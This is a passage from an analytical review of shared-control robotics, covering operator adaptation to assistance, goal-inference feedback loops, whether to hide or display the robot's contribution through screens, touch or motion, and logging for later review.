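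The key presses fit these descriptions. Players changed direction less often at α = 0.5 than at 0, and least often at 1. However, they could have done this without changing their rule for choosing keys. An unaided ball at that speed overshoots a bubble almost at once, so a player who always steers towards the nearest bubble has to keep reversing. With help the ball overshoots less, so the same rule would produce fewer reversals. The random pressing is better evidence against stationarity, because nobody would steer an unassisted ball that way.

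### Reaching a cup against the robot's pull

For the second experiment, Aronson and Short put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The assistance pulled the gripper towards three arbitrary points that formed a triangle around the cups, but the cups themselves were not among its goals. Participants steered the gripper horizontally above the table, then pressed a button to lower it, and could keep steering on the way down.

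Thirty people made four attempts each at α = 0.5, with no practice beforehand, and succeeded in 42 of 120 (35%). The experimenters then adjusted the difficulty for another four attempts:

| Successes in first four attempts | People | Second set | Successes in second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | α = 0.2, half speed | 61 of 64 |
| 2 | 9 | α = 0.5, same speed | 16 of 36 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | α = 0.8, 1.5 times the speed | 10 of 20 |

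Every participant got a cup at least once. Several described finding a position where the gripper would stay above the cup, then lowering the gripper with only small corrections. These stable positions came from the combination of the arm, the false goals and the participant's input, and nobody had designed them. One participant first moved the joystick just to see how the arm responded. A controller that treats every joystick input as evidence of the goal would misinterpret those movements.

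Aronson and Short argue that people could succeed only by compensating for the pull. Their commands did have to compensate, but that doesn't require a new strategy. Someone who pushes right whenever the gripper is left of the cup will automatically correct for a leftward pull, as they would for their own bad aim. Improvement with practice is better evidence of learning than success alone. Participants did succeed more often in the second half of each set, by 0.3 successes per person over four attempts (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56), but they may have just been getting used to a joystick they had never practised with. A comparison group with no false assistance would have helped to distinguish this from learning to compensate.

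### Assistance as part of the machine

Aronson and Short's explanation, which they develop mathematically in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), is that operators learn to steer the assisted robot as a single machine. Control engineers normally distinguish a controller from the plant, the machine it controls. In their analysis, the person is the controller, and the plant includes the assistance as well as the motors and joints. Designing the assistance then means designing a machine that people find easy to steer.

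Unlike an ordinary arm, the assisted robot has a set of goal probabilities that changes with the operator's input. The analysis shows that in open space, the operator is in effect moving a set point, a position where the robot will settle. This is similar to a driver adjusting cruise control, except that the dashboard displays the target speed.

The assistance also limits how the robot can move, whatever the operator intends. Suppose the robot has full control and two possible goals, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. It can move in some direction between them, but no joystick input will make it reverse. The cups in the walkway experiment stood inside the triangle of false goals, where pulls in three directions can in principle cancel out. If the cups had stood outside the triangle, the pulls could not have canceled out above them, and participants might have found the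 task much harder.

### When compensation becomes evidence

The problem with stationarity is easiest to see in a feedback loop. In the earlier case, an operator wants a bowl, but the robot's list contains only two cups. Here the bowl is straight ahead, with one cup to the left and one to the right. The robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the left cup and 0.2 to the right. Its sideways command is 10 cm/s times the difference between these probabilities, so it pulls left at 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 cm/s. With α = 0.5, the operator can cancel this by pushing right at 6 cm/s.

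The robot takes that push as evidence that the operator wants the right-hand cup. Javdani and colleagues' precaution of updating only from the operator's inputs doesn't help here, because the robot's own pull caused the input.

What happens next depends on how much a push changes the robot's estimate of which cup is the target. The table compares two controllers. In the gentle one, a 6 cm/s push doubles the odds that the target is the cup on that side, and in the sensitive one, the same push multiplies those odds by 64. The operator exactly cancels each new pull from the robot.

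| Update | Gentle: odds | Gentle: robot's pull | Sensitive: odds | Sensitive: robot's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4:1 for left | 6 cm/s left | 4:1 for left | 6 cm/s left |
| 1 | 2:1 for left | 3.3 cm/s left | 16:1 for right | 8.8 cm/s right |
| 2 | 1.4:1 for left | 1.5 cm/s left | 28:1 for left | 9.3 cm/s left |
| 3 | 1.1:1 for left | 0.7 cm/s left | 23:1 for right | 9.2 cm/s right |

With the gentle controller, the loop settles. The operator's commands make the two cups equally likely goals, without the operator needing to know that the robot estimates goal probabilities. The pull then disappears, and the operator can stop pushing sideways. The robot's belief is still wrong, since the operator wants neither cup, but the arm goes where the operator wants.

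With the sensitive controller, each correction by the operator makes the robot pull the other way, which then needs another correction. In this example, the cycle continues whenever a 6 cm/s push multiplies the odds by more than about 11. Increasing α lowers that threshold. At α = 0.8, the operator has to push four times as hard to cancel the same pull, which gives the robot more misleading evidence, so a multiplier of just over 1.8 for a 6 cm/s push is enough. Human reaction time also makes the problem worse, because a controller that reads the joystick 15 times a second would take about six readings of an outdated push before an operator with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds changed it.

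If the operator did want the right-hand cup, the same push would be good evidence of that goal, and the loop would settle with the robot helping. The controller can't distinguish between these cases based on one push alone.

Operators also have to fight the evidence a controller has accumulated about their goal. If the controller simply adds up the evidence, an operator who has pushed towards one cup for three seconds must push just as clearly towards the other for three seconds before the odds are even again. If the designer instead makes it discard a tenth of its accumulated evidence at each reading, seven opposite readings are enough, however long the first push lasted. But evidence for a correct goal will then also fade when the operator lets go of the stick.

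A more ambitious remedy is to model how the person responds to the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns that wrong assumptions about the person's behaviour may reduce their authority as well as performance. Its controller learns models of people who reason about the robot to different depths, estimates which model fits the current user, and adjusts its help to suit.

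### A robot that tests whether the person will give way

Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot designed to make use of people's tendency to adapt to it. When the robot has information that one goal is better, for instance because the bottle at the other goal is too heavy to lift, it moves toward the better goal and monitors whether the person switches to it.

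One model gives each person an adaptability between 0 and 1, the probability of switching to the robot's apparent goal at each step. The robot estimates this number from the person's joystick inputs. Suppose it first treats 0.25 and 0.75 as equally likely. If the person keeps pushing left while the robot clearly heads right, the chance that adaptability is 0.25 rises to 75% after the first refusal and 90% after the second.

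The robot's reward function determines how long it persists in disagreeing with the person. In the experiment, reaching the better bottle earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. At the maximum penalty, about three steps of disagreement cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage, so the robot soon yields to a stubborn person.

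Fifty-one people each used a joystick three times to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. They first said which bottle they wanted, and the experimenters then set the other one as the "better" bottle. In one group the robot always went for the better bottle, in another it always followed the person's preference, and in the third it estimated how adaptable the person was.

Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot, 12 guided the arm at least once to the bottle they hadn't originally chosen, and nine did so on the last attempt. Only two of the 17 people who used the obedient robot changed bottles. Performance was highest with the fixed robot and lowest with the obedient one. People gave the adaptive robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, which was higher than the fixed robot's rating and not significantly different from the obedient robot's.

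This is good evidence that a robot's motion can change what people ask for. The performance result adds little to that, because the score depended only on which bottle the arm reached, and the "better" bottle was no better for the participants. Groups of 16 and 17 are also too small to show that people trusted the adaptive and obedient robots equally. The experimenters had told both of those groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The group with the fixed robot apparently got no such warning, and the lack of one may have lowered their trust.

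The logs of such a robot could be misleading. Once a person switches to the bottle the robot chose, their command matches the robot's, so the input modification falls to zero even though the robot picked the goal.

### Compensating without knowing

People can adapt this well to a partner whose actions they can't see. In each of three experiments in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. An algorithm also affected the bar's height by choosing a number that the screen never showed.

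The person finds the best available response, but the algorithm's rule determines what that response is. For example, suppose the bar vanishes when the two numbers add up to 4. The person settles at 4 if the algorithm always contributes 0, and at 2 if it always copies the person's number.

In the third experiment, the algorithm tried pairs of slightly different rules, measured which served its own objective better, and moved in that direction. After repeated adjustments, participants' actions had shifted towards the algorithm's optimum at their own expense, although they were still responding about as well as the rule allowed. Chasnov and colleagues used an abstract game with deliberately conflicting objectives, so the result shows that such a shift is possible but doesn't measure what assistive robots do.

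Amirshirzad, Kumru and Öztop (2019), in *Human adaptation to human–robot shared control*, found something similar with a helpful robot. Over four days, 20 people learned to move a ball to a chosen position on a tray held by a robot. Nobody explained the robot's role, and its behaviour kept changing as it re-estimated the goal. People still learned faster when the robot shared control than when it only followed their commands.

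An operator's skill is poor evidence of how they believe control is split with the robot. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's drawing task, people corrected for a rotated line while misjudging which way their hand had moved. An operator who smoothly cancels a leftward pull might know that the robot is blending in its own commands, or might think the arm has a loose joint. Aronson and Short asked people how far the robot's success depended on their input, but didn't score the answers against α.

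Operators may not compensate for a change even when they know about it. Drivers who knew that the ratio between their steering wheel and front wheels had changed still steered differently and less well at first. Similarly, an operator who is told that α is now 0.6 may understand the change well before they adjust their commands to it.

### When the help changes or stops

An operator who has learned to cancel the assistance's pull will overcorrect when the pull disappears. In the bowl example, the operator begins by pushing right at 6 cm/s to keep the gripper going straight. If the assistance then cuts out, the whole push reaches the motors, and the gripper moves 3 cm to the right in half a second. If α drops only to 0.2, the sideways speed is still 3.6 cm/s. An operator who has learned to be passive, like Javdani and colleagues' participant who let the robot do most of the work, would instead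 see the arm stop.

Driving simulators show such aftereffects with forces on the steering wheel. When a strong force that had continuously guided drivers towards the lane centre stopped just before a bend, they strayed further than drivers who had steered unaided, though they soon recovered. A system that pushed only when the car was well off centre left no clear aftereffect, and most drivers didn't notice that it had gone. A safety filter that rarely acts may be similar, so an operator could lose its protection without knowing. That loss would be more dangerous if the operator had come to over-rely on the filter, a problem that the racing study's unassisted session was suited to detect.

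No experiment covered here abruptly switched off a blend after people had got used to it. The closest evidence comes from people who moved between versions of the help. One of Aronson and Short's bubble players tried an old strategy at α = 1 before realising it no longer worked. In the walkway experiment, the triangle of false goals pointed the opposite way in the second set. The nine people who stayed at the same difficulty succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts before the reversal and 16 of 36 after it. Perhaps relearning the pull cancelled the benefit of practice, but nine people are too few to tell.

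Assistance that keeps adjusting itself may never behave consistently enough for operators to learn it. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, operators felt more in control when the assistance adapted to their state than when it was fixed, but they were slightly less satisfied with the task. The paper attributes the lower satisfaction to mild unpredictability early on and too little time for the operator and system to adjust to each other.

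Assistance can also teach operators. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) reports that a robot that assesses each user action improves learning, but notes that few training robots have clearly outperformed unassisted practice. *Task Based Assistance for Software Enabled Biomedical Devices* describes a similar method, which physically accepts, rejects or replaces the user's actions, and reports that people still performed well the week after training.

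The longer-term effects of assistance are largely unknown, because most of the experiments that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed lasted less than an hour. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that over months people may change which tasks they choose as well as how they steer. Someone whose robot is good at making coffee and bad at making tea might drink more coffee, and comparing joystick commands with motor commands wouldn't reveal that change.

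## Should the robot's contribution be hidden or shown?

People often perform better with shared control but still don't want it. Some engineers think this is because operators feel conflict when the robot visibly departs from their commands, and would hide the robot's contribution. Others think operators object because they can't tell what the robot is doing, and would make its contribution visible.

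### The case for hiding it

Suppose a telepresence robot swerves around a box that its camera doesn't show. The software has worked as intended, but it seems to the driver that the robot disobeyed. Engineers at Ricoh and Kyushu University, who developed a method called Illusory Control in 2021, argue that such moments cause strong stress and make people less willing to accept the robot. They say the robot would ideally avoid the box without the driver noticing. In cars too, according to *Towards Human-Centered Haptic Shared Autonomy for Assisted Driving Systems*, users become dissatisfied and often abandon the system when they and the automation push against each other on the same wheel or joystick.

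Supporters of hiding the robot's contribution can also argue that people accept help that feels like their own action. The students steering a dot felt more in control when a program secretly discarded their wrong turns, and some users of the artificial hand took credit for its grip when the help coincided with their own reaction. A display would draw attention to help that people had been happy to treat as their own.

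Illusory Control accepts that showing the robot's intentions may make people more willing to use it. But it argues that conflict can still occur as long as two controllers share one robot, because explaining a swerve doesn't prevent it. It therefore gives the operator a different robot to drive.

### Driving a robot that isn't there

In Illusory Control, the operator drives a simulated robot through a 3D copy of the building. The simulated robot obeys every command. The software repeatedly sends the simulated robot's position to the real robot as a destination, and the real robot plans its own route there, avoiding obstacles or stopping when it has to. The operator sees only the copy, so the real robot's detours never appear on the screen.

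The two robots drift apart. If the simulated one moves at 50 cm per second and the real one averages 30, the gap reaches 2 metres after ten seconds. When the gap passes a threshold, the system tries to slow the operator down without their noticing. The developers say the aim is to "hijack the operator thoughts". The system can reduce the simulated robot's speed, blur the picture so that the operator chooses to drive more carefully, or place an imaginary obstacle in the way.

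Nine people each drove one run with direct teleoperation, one with ordinary shared control that steered around obstacles, and one with each of the three ways of slowing the operator. The course included an obstacle that the driver couldn't see. Both the "real" and the copied building were simulations.

Drivers finished sooner with Illusory Control than with direct teleoperation. They also agreed more strongly that the robot was working "according to my will" than with either conventional method. On a standard usability questionnaire, only the version that reduced the speed scored significantly better than direct teleoperation. But drivers noticed the change in speed in all three versions, and it surprised them and made the robot harder to drive as they wanted.

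The time saving isn't convincing, because the developers measured only how long the simulated robot took to reach the goal. That robot could drive straight through obstacles, while people using direct teleoperation had to find their way around an obstacle by trial and error. The real robot might have arrived much later. The ratings of control are easier to believe, but they may accurately describe only the simulated robot, which did whatever the driver asked.

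Five of the nine participants had the method explained to them beforehand. The other four weren't told about the slowing, the blur or the imaginary obstacles. The two groups' results didn't differ significantly, but a test on groups this small would detect only a very large difference. Comparing each informed participant with each uninformed one gives 20 pairs, and a standard rank test would reach significance only if the same group had the higher result in at least 19 of them.

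If explaining the method makes no difference, the case for secrecy is weaker, because the designer could tell every driver about it without reducing their feeling of control. The experiment by Inoue and colleagues also suggests that people can be told, since announced help still raised their sense of control.

### Showing the goal and the path

*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) tried the opposite remedy for the same reluctance to accept help. Twenty-seven people wore augmented-reality headsets, which draw images over the wearer's view, and used a game controller to make a robot arm grasp four objects. One group saw nothing about the assistance. A second saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal, once its probability passed 50%. A third saw the sphere and a series of ghostly grippers marking the robot's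 planned path. Everyone first used the arm unaided, then with arbitration weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in varying order.

| Display | Part of the movement with no input from the user | Predictability, out of 5 | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path left the robot alone for significantly more of the movement and found it more predictable. Seeing only the goal made no significant difference to either measure, and usability did not differ significantly between the groups. With about nine people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from showing the goal alone or a real gain in usability.

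Belsare and colleagues got a different result when the feedback showed only the goal. In their 2026 study, 25 people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with a robot arm that blended its commands with theirs. The study used the same controller with four versions of the feedback. Two used a tablet, which showed either a box around the robot's best guess at the goal or boxes around every candidate with confidence scores. The other two used a voice in the headphones, which announced either the best guess or the likely candidates with percentages.

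All four versions significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess was right. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers treated as a measure of corrections. Confidence scores did not further improve either measure.

The two studies may disagree because knowing the robot's goal helps a person predict its movement more in one system than in the other. Belsare and colleagues' earlier system, on which this study built, moved straight towards its goal, so someone who knew the goal could work out the path. Brooks and Szafir's robot followed a demonstrated grasp with two or three intermediate positions, and might briefly move away from an object it was about to pick up. The studies also measured different things, and a person can give the robot better evidence of their goal without taking their hand off the stick.

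Trust rose significantly only in the recycling task and only with the single box, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The preferred display also depended on the scene. On the shelving task, 52% of participants preferred to see all the confidence scores, but only 16% did on the more cluttered recycling task, where 48% preferred the single box. Hardly anyone chose the detailed voice, and one participant found it so distracting that they "couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

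Showing the robot's contribution doesn't seem to make people feel overruled, which supporters of hiding it might fear. In *SUBTA* (2026), a study of two-handed teleoperation for assembly, people rated their control slightly higher when visual guidance was added to assistance that already altered the motion, at about 5.8 compared with 5.4. The difference wasn't significant with 12 people, so the result only makes a large loss of perceived control unlikely.

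### Showing it through touch

A force on the operator's hand or body can show the robot's contribution without taking up screen space. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) report both benefits named in the title of *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, but they tested only one kind of feedback. In *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Baek, Chang and Ramos (2022) came closer to testing the effect of hiding directly, because they compared a correction the operator could feel with one the operator could not.

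Their operators wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated humanoid on wheels by leaning. In one condition, the software turned the robot away from obstacles without any signal to the operator. In another, motors pushed on the operator's torso but the software didn't change the steering. A third condition did both, with the push starting 25% further from the obstacle so that the operator felt it before the robot turned.

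In a familiar course with fixed obstacles, the silent correction led to the fewest collisions. Five people made five runs each in every condition, and the reported averages work out to three collisions in 25 runs with the silent correction, seven with no help and eight when operators could also feel the correction. Once people had learned the best route, the push they felt resisted movements they had already planned. But with moving obstacles in a familiar course, the silent correction did worst, with nine collisions compared with four for no help. Operators complained that the robot turned unexpectedly.

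In unfamiliar courses, the combination generally did best and most people preferred it. On a dark course, seven people had about 25 collisions in 35 runs without help and six with the combination, which also beat the silent correction on every performance measure. Baek and colleagues conclude that people used the push to understand where the robot was about to turn.

That may be only part of the explanation. These operators steered by leaning, so a push on the torso could move them and change their command directly. The force was therefore a second form of assistance as well as a signal. The samples were also very small, and all the participants were men.

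Not everyone who has felt such feedback prefers it. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), seven participants preferred a device that pushed back, while five preferred an ordinary joystick for its simplicity.

### Showing it through motion

A robot can also signal its goal by how it moves. The method in *Legible Shared Autonomy* gives each possible robot action a score:

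score = λ × log(P(action | inferred goal) / P(action | likeliest rival goal)) + progress towards the inferred goal

P is the probability that a person pursuing that goal would make that movement. If the robot is reaching for a tissue next to a cup, a movement along the shortest path might be only 1.1 times as likely for the tissue as for the cup, while swinging wide on the tissue's side might be four times as likely. Swinging wide makes less progress but reveals the goal sooner, and λ determines how much progress the robot gives up for clarity.

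Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two goals so close together that the direct paths to them looked almost the same. The simulation paused halfway, and participants said which goal they thought the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance they were right in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. With legible motion they were right in 96% or 99%, depending on the strength of the effect. The scene was deliberately ambiguous, but the result confirms that an operator can watch an assisted movement closely and still not know where it is heading.

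Another 15 people used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced the average size of their joystick inputs by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. They rated the robot as much more intuitive when it moved legibly. In the simulation, some participants found the strongest version too assertive.

This method communicates by changing the robot's movement, so it can increase the difference between what the operator commands and what the robot does. The researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that legible motion could then make the mistake harder to ignore. An operator who notices the mistake sooner can correct it sooner, but the correction may take more effort because the robot takes more authority when it is confident.

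### How a display changes the operator's commands

Displays change how people use the joystick, and the robot treats that input as evidence of their goal. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*. Twenty-five people online watched the start of a robot's movement and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Another ten used a gamepad to guide a real arm. In half the trials, a screen showed the probability the robot gave to each goal. People steered less when they could see these probabilities.

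The researchers conclude that people intervene more when the robot is visibly wrong and let go when it is right. However, their reported tests compare the total amount of input. This is good evidence that people let go, but it doesn't show separately that they catch more mistakes.

They then changed how the robot interprets a push. In their model, effort costs a person more when the robot already believes in the goal that person wants, because they could have let go. The cost of a push is

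change in distance to the goal + b(goal) × size of the push

where b(goal) is the probability on the screen. Suppose the screen shows 80% for cup A and 20% for cup B, and the operator makes a push of size 1 that brings the gripper equally closer to both. A controller that ignored the display would learn nothing from it. In the new model, with its sensitivity setting at 1, the push is e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely from someone who wants B. The probability of A falls from 80% to 69%. Letting go doesn't change the probabilities in this simplified formula, but the robot gradually raises α while the stick is idle.

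In a test with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, participants used fewer inputs with this method than with an earlier controller, with or without the screen. They also felt that the robot was easier to control. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new interpretation of pushes, because the method also raises α when people let go, which would itself reduce input.

Adding a display to a finished controller may therefore make its goal inference worse. Conversely, if a controller is designed for operators who have read the display, it will treat an ordinary push as an objection when the screen fails or the operator looks away.

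### Showing the difference itself

The displays described so far show what the robot intends. Van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026), in *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation*, instead displayed the difference between where the operator had told the robot to go and where it was.

Their operators moved two robot arms with handheld controllers. Each controller set an invisible target, and the software pulled the arm towards it as if by a spring. At the stiffness they used, 200 newtons per metre, a target 5 cm beyond the arm's position produces a pull of 10 newtons. To grip a box between the two arms, the operator has to place both targets inside it. The arms look the same whether they are touching the box lightly or squeezing it, so the operator can't tell from the motion how hard the arms are pressing.

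The headset displayed each target as a translucent blue disk joined to the arm by a line. Seventeen people moved a box to marked positions with and without this display. With the display, they were 24% faster when they had to lift the box, but no faster when they could slide it along the table, where a poor grip mattered less. Ratings of workload and usability hardly changed.

Without the display, one participant thought the robot was overshooting. The display showed them that they were moving the target too far, and faster than the arm could follow. They had blamed the robot for their own command. Some operators make the opposite mistake and take credit for the robot's corrections.

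The study involved no autonomous goal-seeking, so it doesn't show that the same display would help in a blend. It does suggest that showing the discrepancy visually helps when the operator has to regulate it. But eight participants complained that the disks sometimes blocked their view. One found them useful for learning how the system worked but wanted them gone afterwards.

### Which displays reveal the operator's share?

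In the two-cup example, the operator commands (10, 0), the robot's own command is (6, 8), and an α of 0.4 gives (8.4, 3.2), all in cm/s forwards and to the left. A designer could show any of four things:

| What the screen shows | In the example | What the operator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred goal | A box around cup A | Where the robot is trying to go | The operator's share and the size of the change |
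| Planned path | A line to cup A | How the robot would get there | The same |
| Weight | "Robot 40%" | How far the arm would follow a different command | The direction and size of the change now |
| Correction | An arrow for 1.6 cm/s backwards and 3.2 to the left | How much the software is changing the command now | How far the arm would follow a different command |

Displaying the robot's goal and path helps the operator predict what it will do, but doesn't show how much each of them controls the movement. Brooks and Szafir's sphere and ghostly grippers could look the same at an α of 0.25 and at 0.99, although the robot's weight was almost four times as large at 0.99. An operator could predict the movement perfectly and still believe they had produced it themselves.

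The weight describes authority directly, but when the operator and the robot both steer straight for cup A, the screen could accurately show "Robot 80%" even though the robot changes nothing. Operators might reasonably ask what the 80% had done. Participants who had such a percentage on screen and a dial to change it mostly did not adjust it.

An arrow for the correction has the opposite weakness, because it disappears when the two commands agree and an operator could then conclude that the robot had no authority. But software can calculate the correction for any design that logs both commands, including a safety filter or a learned policy with no α. The racing study used arrows of this kind.

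In a simple blend, the operator can work out the robot's command if the screen shows both the weight α and the correction. Dividing the correction by α gives (−4, 8), and adding that to the operator's command gives the robot's command, (6, 8). An operator wouldn't do this arithmetic while reaching for a cup, but the screen could draw the result. If a filter follows the blend, the screen would need a separate arrow for each layer.

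### What each choice costs

Showing the robot's contribution has well-documented drawbacks. Boxes and disks cover part of the scene, speech competes with steering, forces can resist a movement the operator has already planned, and legible motion takes longer. A display may also encourage people to rely on the robot too much. Brooks and Szafir counted hands-off time as acceptance of help, but letting go of the controls is an improvement only when the robot is right.

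Hiding the robot's help has drawbacks that these experiments were less likely to detect. A participant who overestimates their skill after a half-hour session looks like a satisfied user, but an employee who makes the same mistake may accept a job on a robot that gives no help. Hidden help also makes faults harder to diagnose, as when people sharing a virtual hand mistook their partner's movements for glitches.

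Illusory Control adds a danger that an ordinary blend doesn't have, because it has to hide the real camera view to hide the real robot's detours. If someone walks into the corridor and the 3D copy doesn't include them, the operator can't see them or decide to stop. The system then depends entirely on the robot's own sensors, even though one of the main reasons to have an operator is to notice what a machine has missed.

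Hiding the robot's contribution also denies the operator a choice. An operator who knows that software may override them can accept this, ask for different settings or refuse the work. The choice matters most when other people hold the operator responsible for what the robot does, as colleagues may with a telepresence robot.

However, a designer can get consent without showing an arrow for every correction, by explaining before the first session that the robot will adjust commands, roughly how much and when. The screen can then stay clear. An operator could also agree not to see small corrections. I think this answers most of the practical case for hiding, because the evidence that displays distract people concerns continuous signals, and nothing here shows that a prior explanation makes the robot's help less effective. But an explanation won't tell the operator which object the robot has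 inferred as the target at a given moment. When objects are close together, the operator may still need a box on the screen to show this.

### Keeping a record for afterwards

Logging both commands works with either a hidden or a visible design and doesn't demand the operator's attention during the task. A reviewer can later replay the movement, draw the commanded and executed motions side by side, and slow down the moments when they differed.

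A useful log would include the operator's command, the blended command, the executed command and the robot's measured motion, all timestamped by a common clock. It should also record α, the probability of each goal, which limit the filter was enforcing, and what the operator's screen was showing. Belsare and colleagues recorded the robot's state, the joystick inputs and the inferred goal throughout each trial, which was enough to calculate how often the robot inferred the right goal but wouldn't be enough to tell whether a blend or a filter had changed the operator's command.

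Storage is rarely an obstacle. Forty numbers of eight bytes each, saved 50 times a second, take up about 58 megabytes an hour before compression.

In Illusory Control, the simulated robot does exactly what the operator commands, so comparing the commands with the simulated robot's motion would show no input modification. An investigator would need the log to include the real robot's path and the time at which the display slowed, blurred or showed an obstacle that wasn't there.

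Records can reveal patterns that no one would notice live. For example, an operator who saw how often the electrical-switching humanoid's filter acted from each starting position might stand the robot further from the protected switch. Replay can also help people adjust the assistance, as in Zhang and Tron's system for flying robots.

A log can help explain an accident afterward, but it can't prevent that accident. Operators can use it to correct their beliefs about what the robot contributed, but only if they see it themselves, rather than just the manufacturer or employer. Detailed records of every hand movement can also be used to monitor workers, so operators need to know who can read them and for what purpose.

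None of these experiments tested whether a replay corrects people's beliefs. Researchers could ask operators to estimate how much of a movement was theirs, show half of them the two recorded paths, and ask everyone again after a second attempt. This would also show whether people learn to recognise the robot's contribution or need the record each time.
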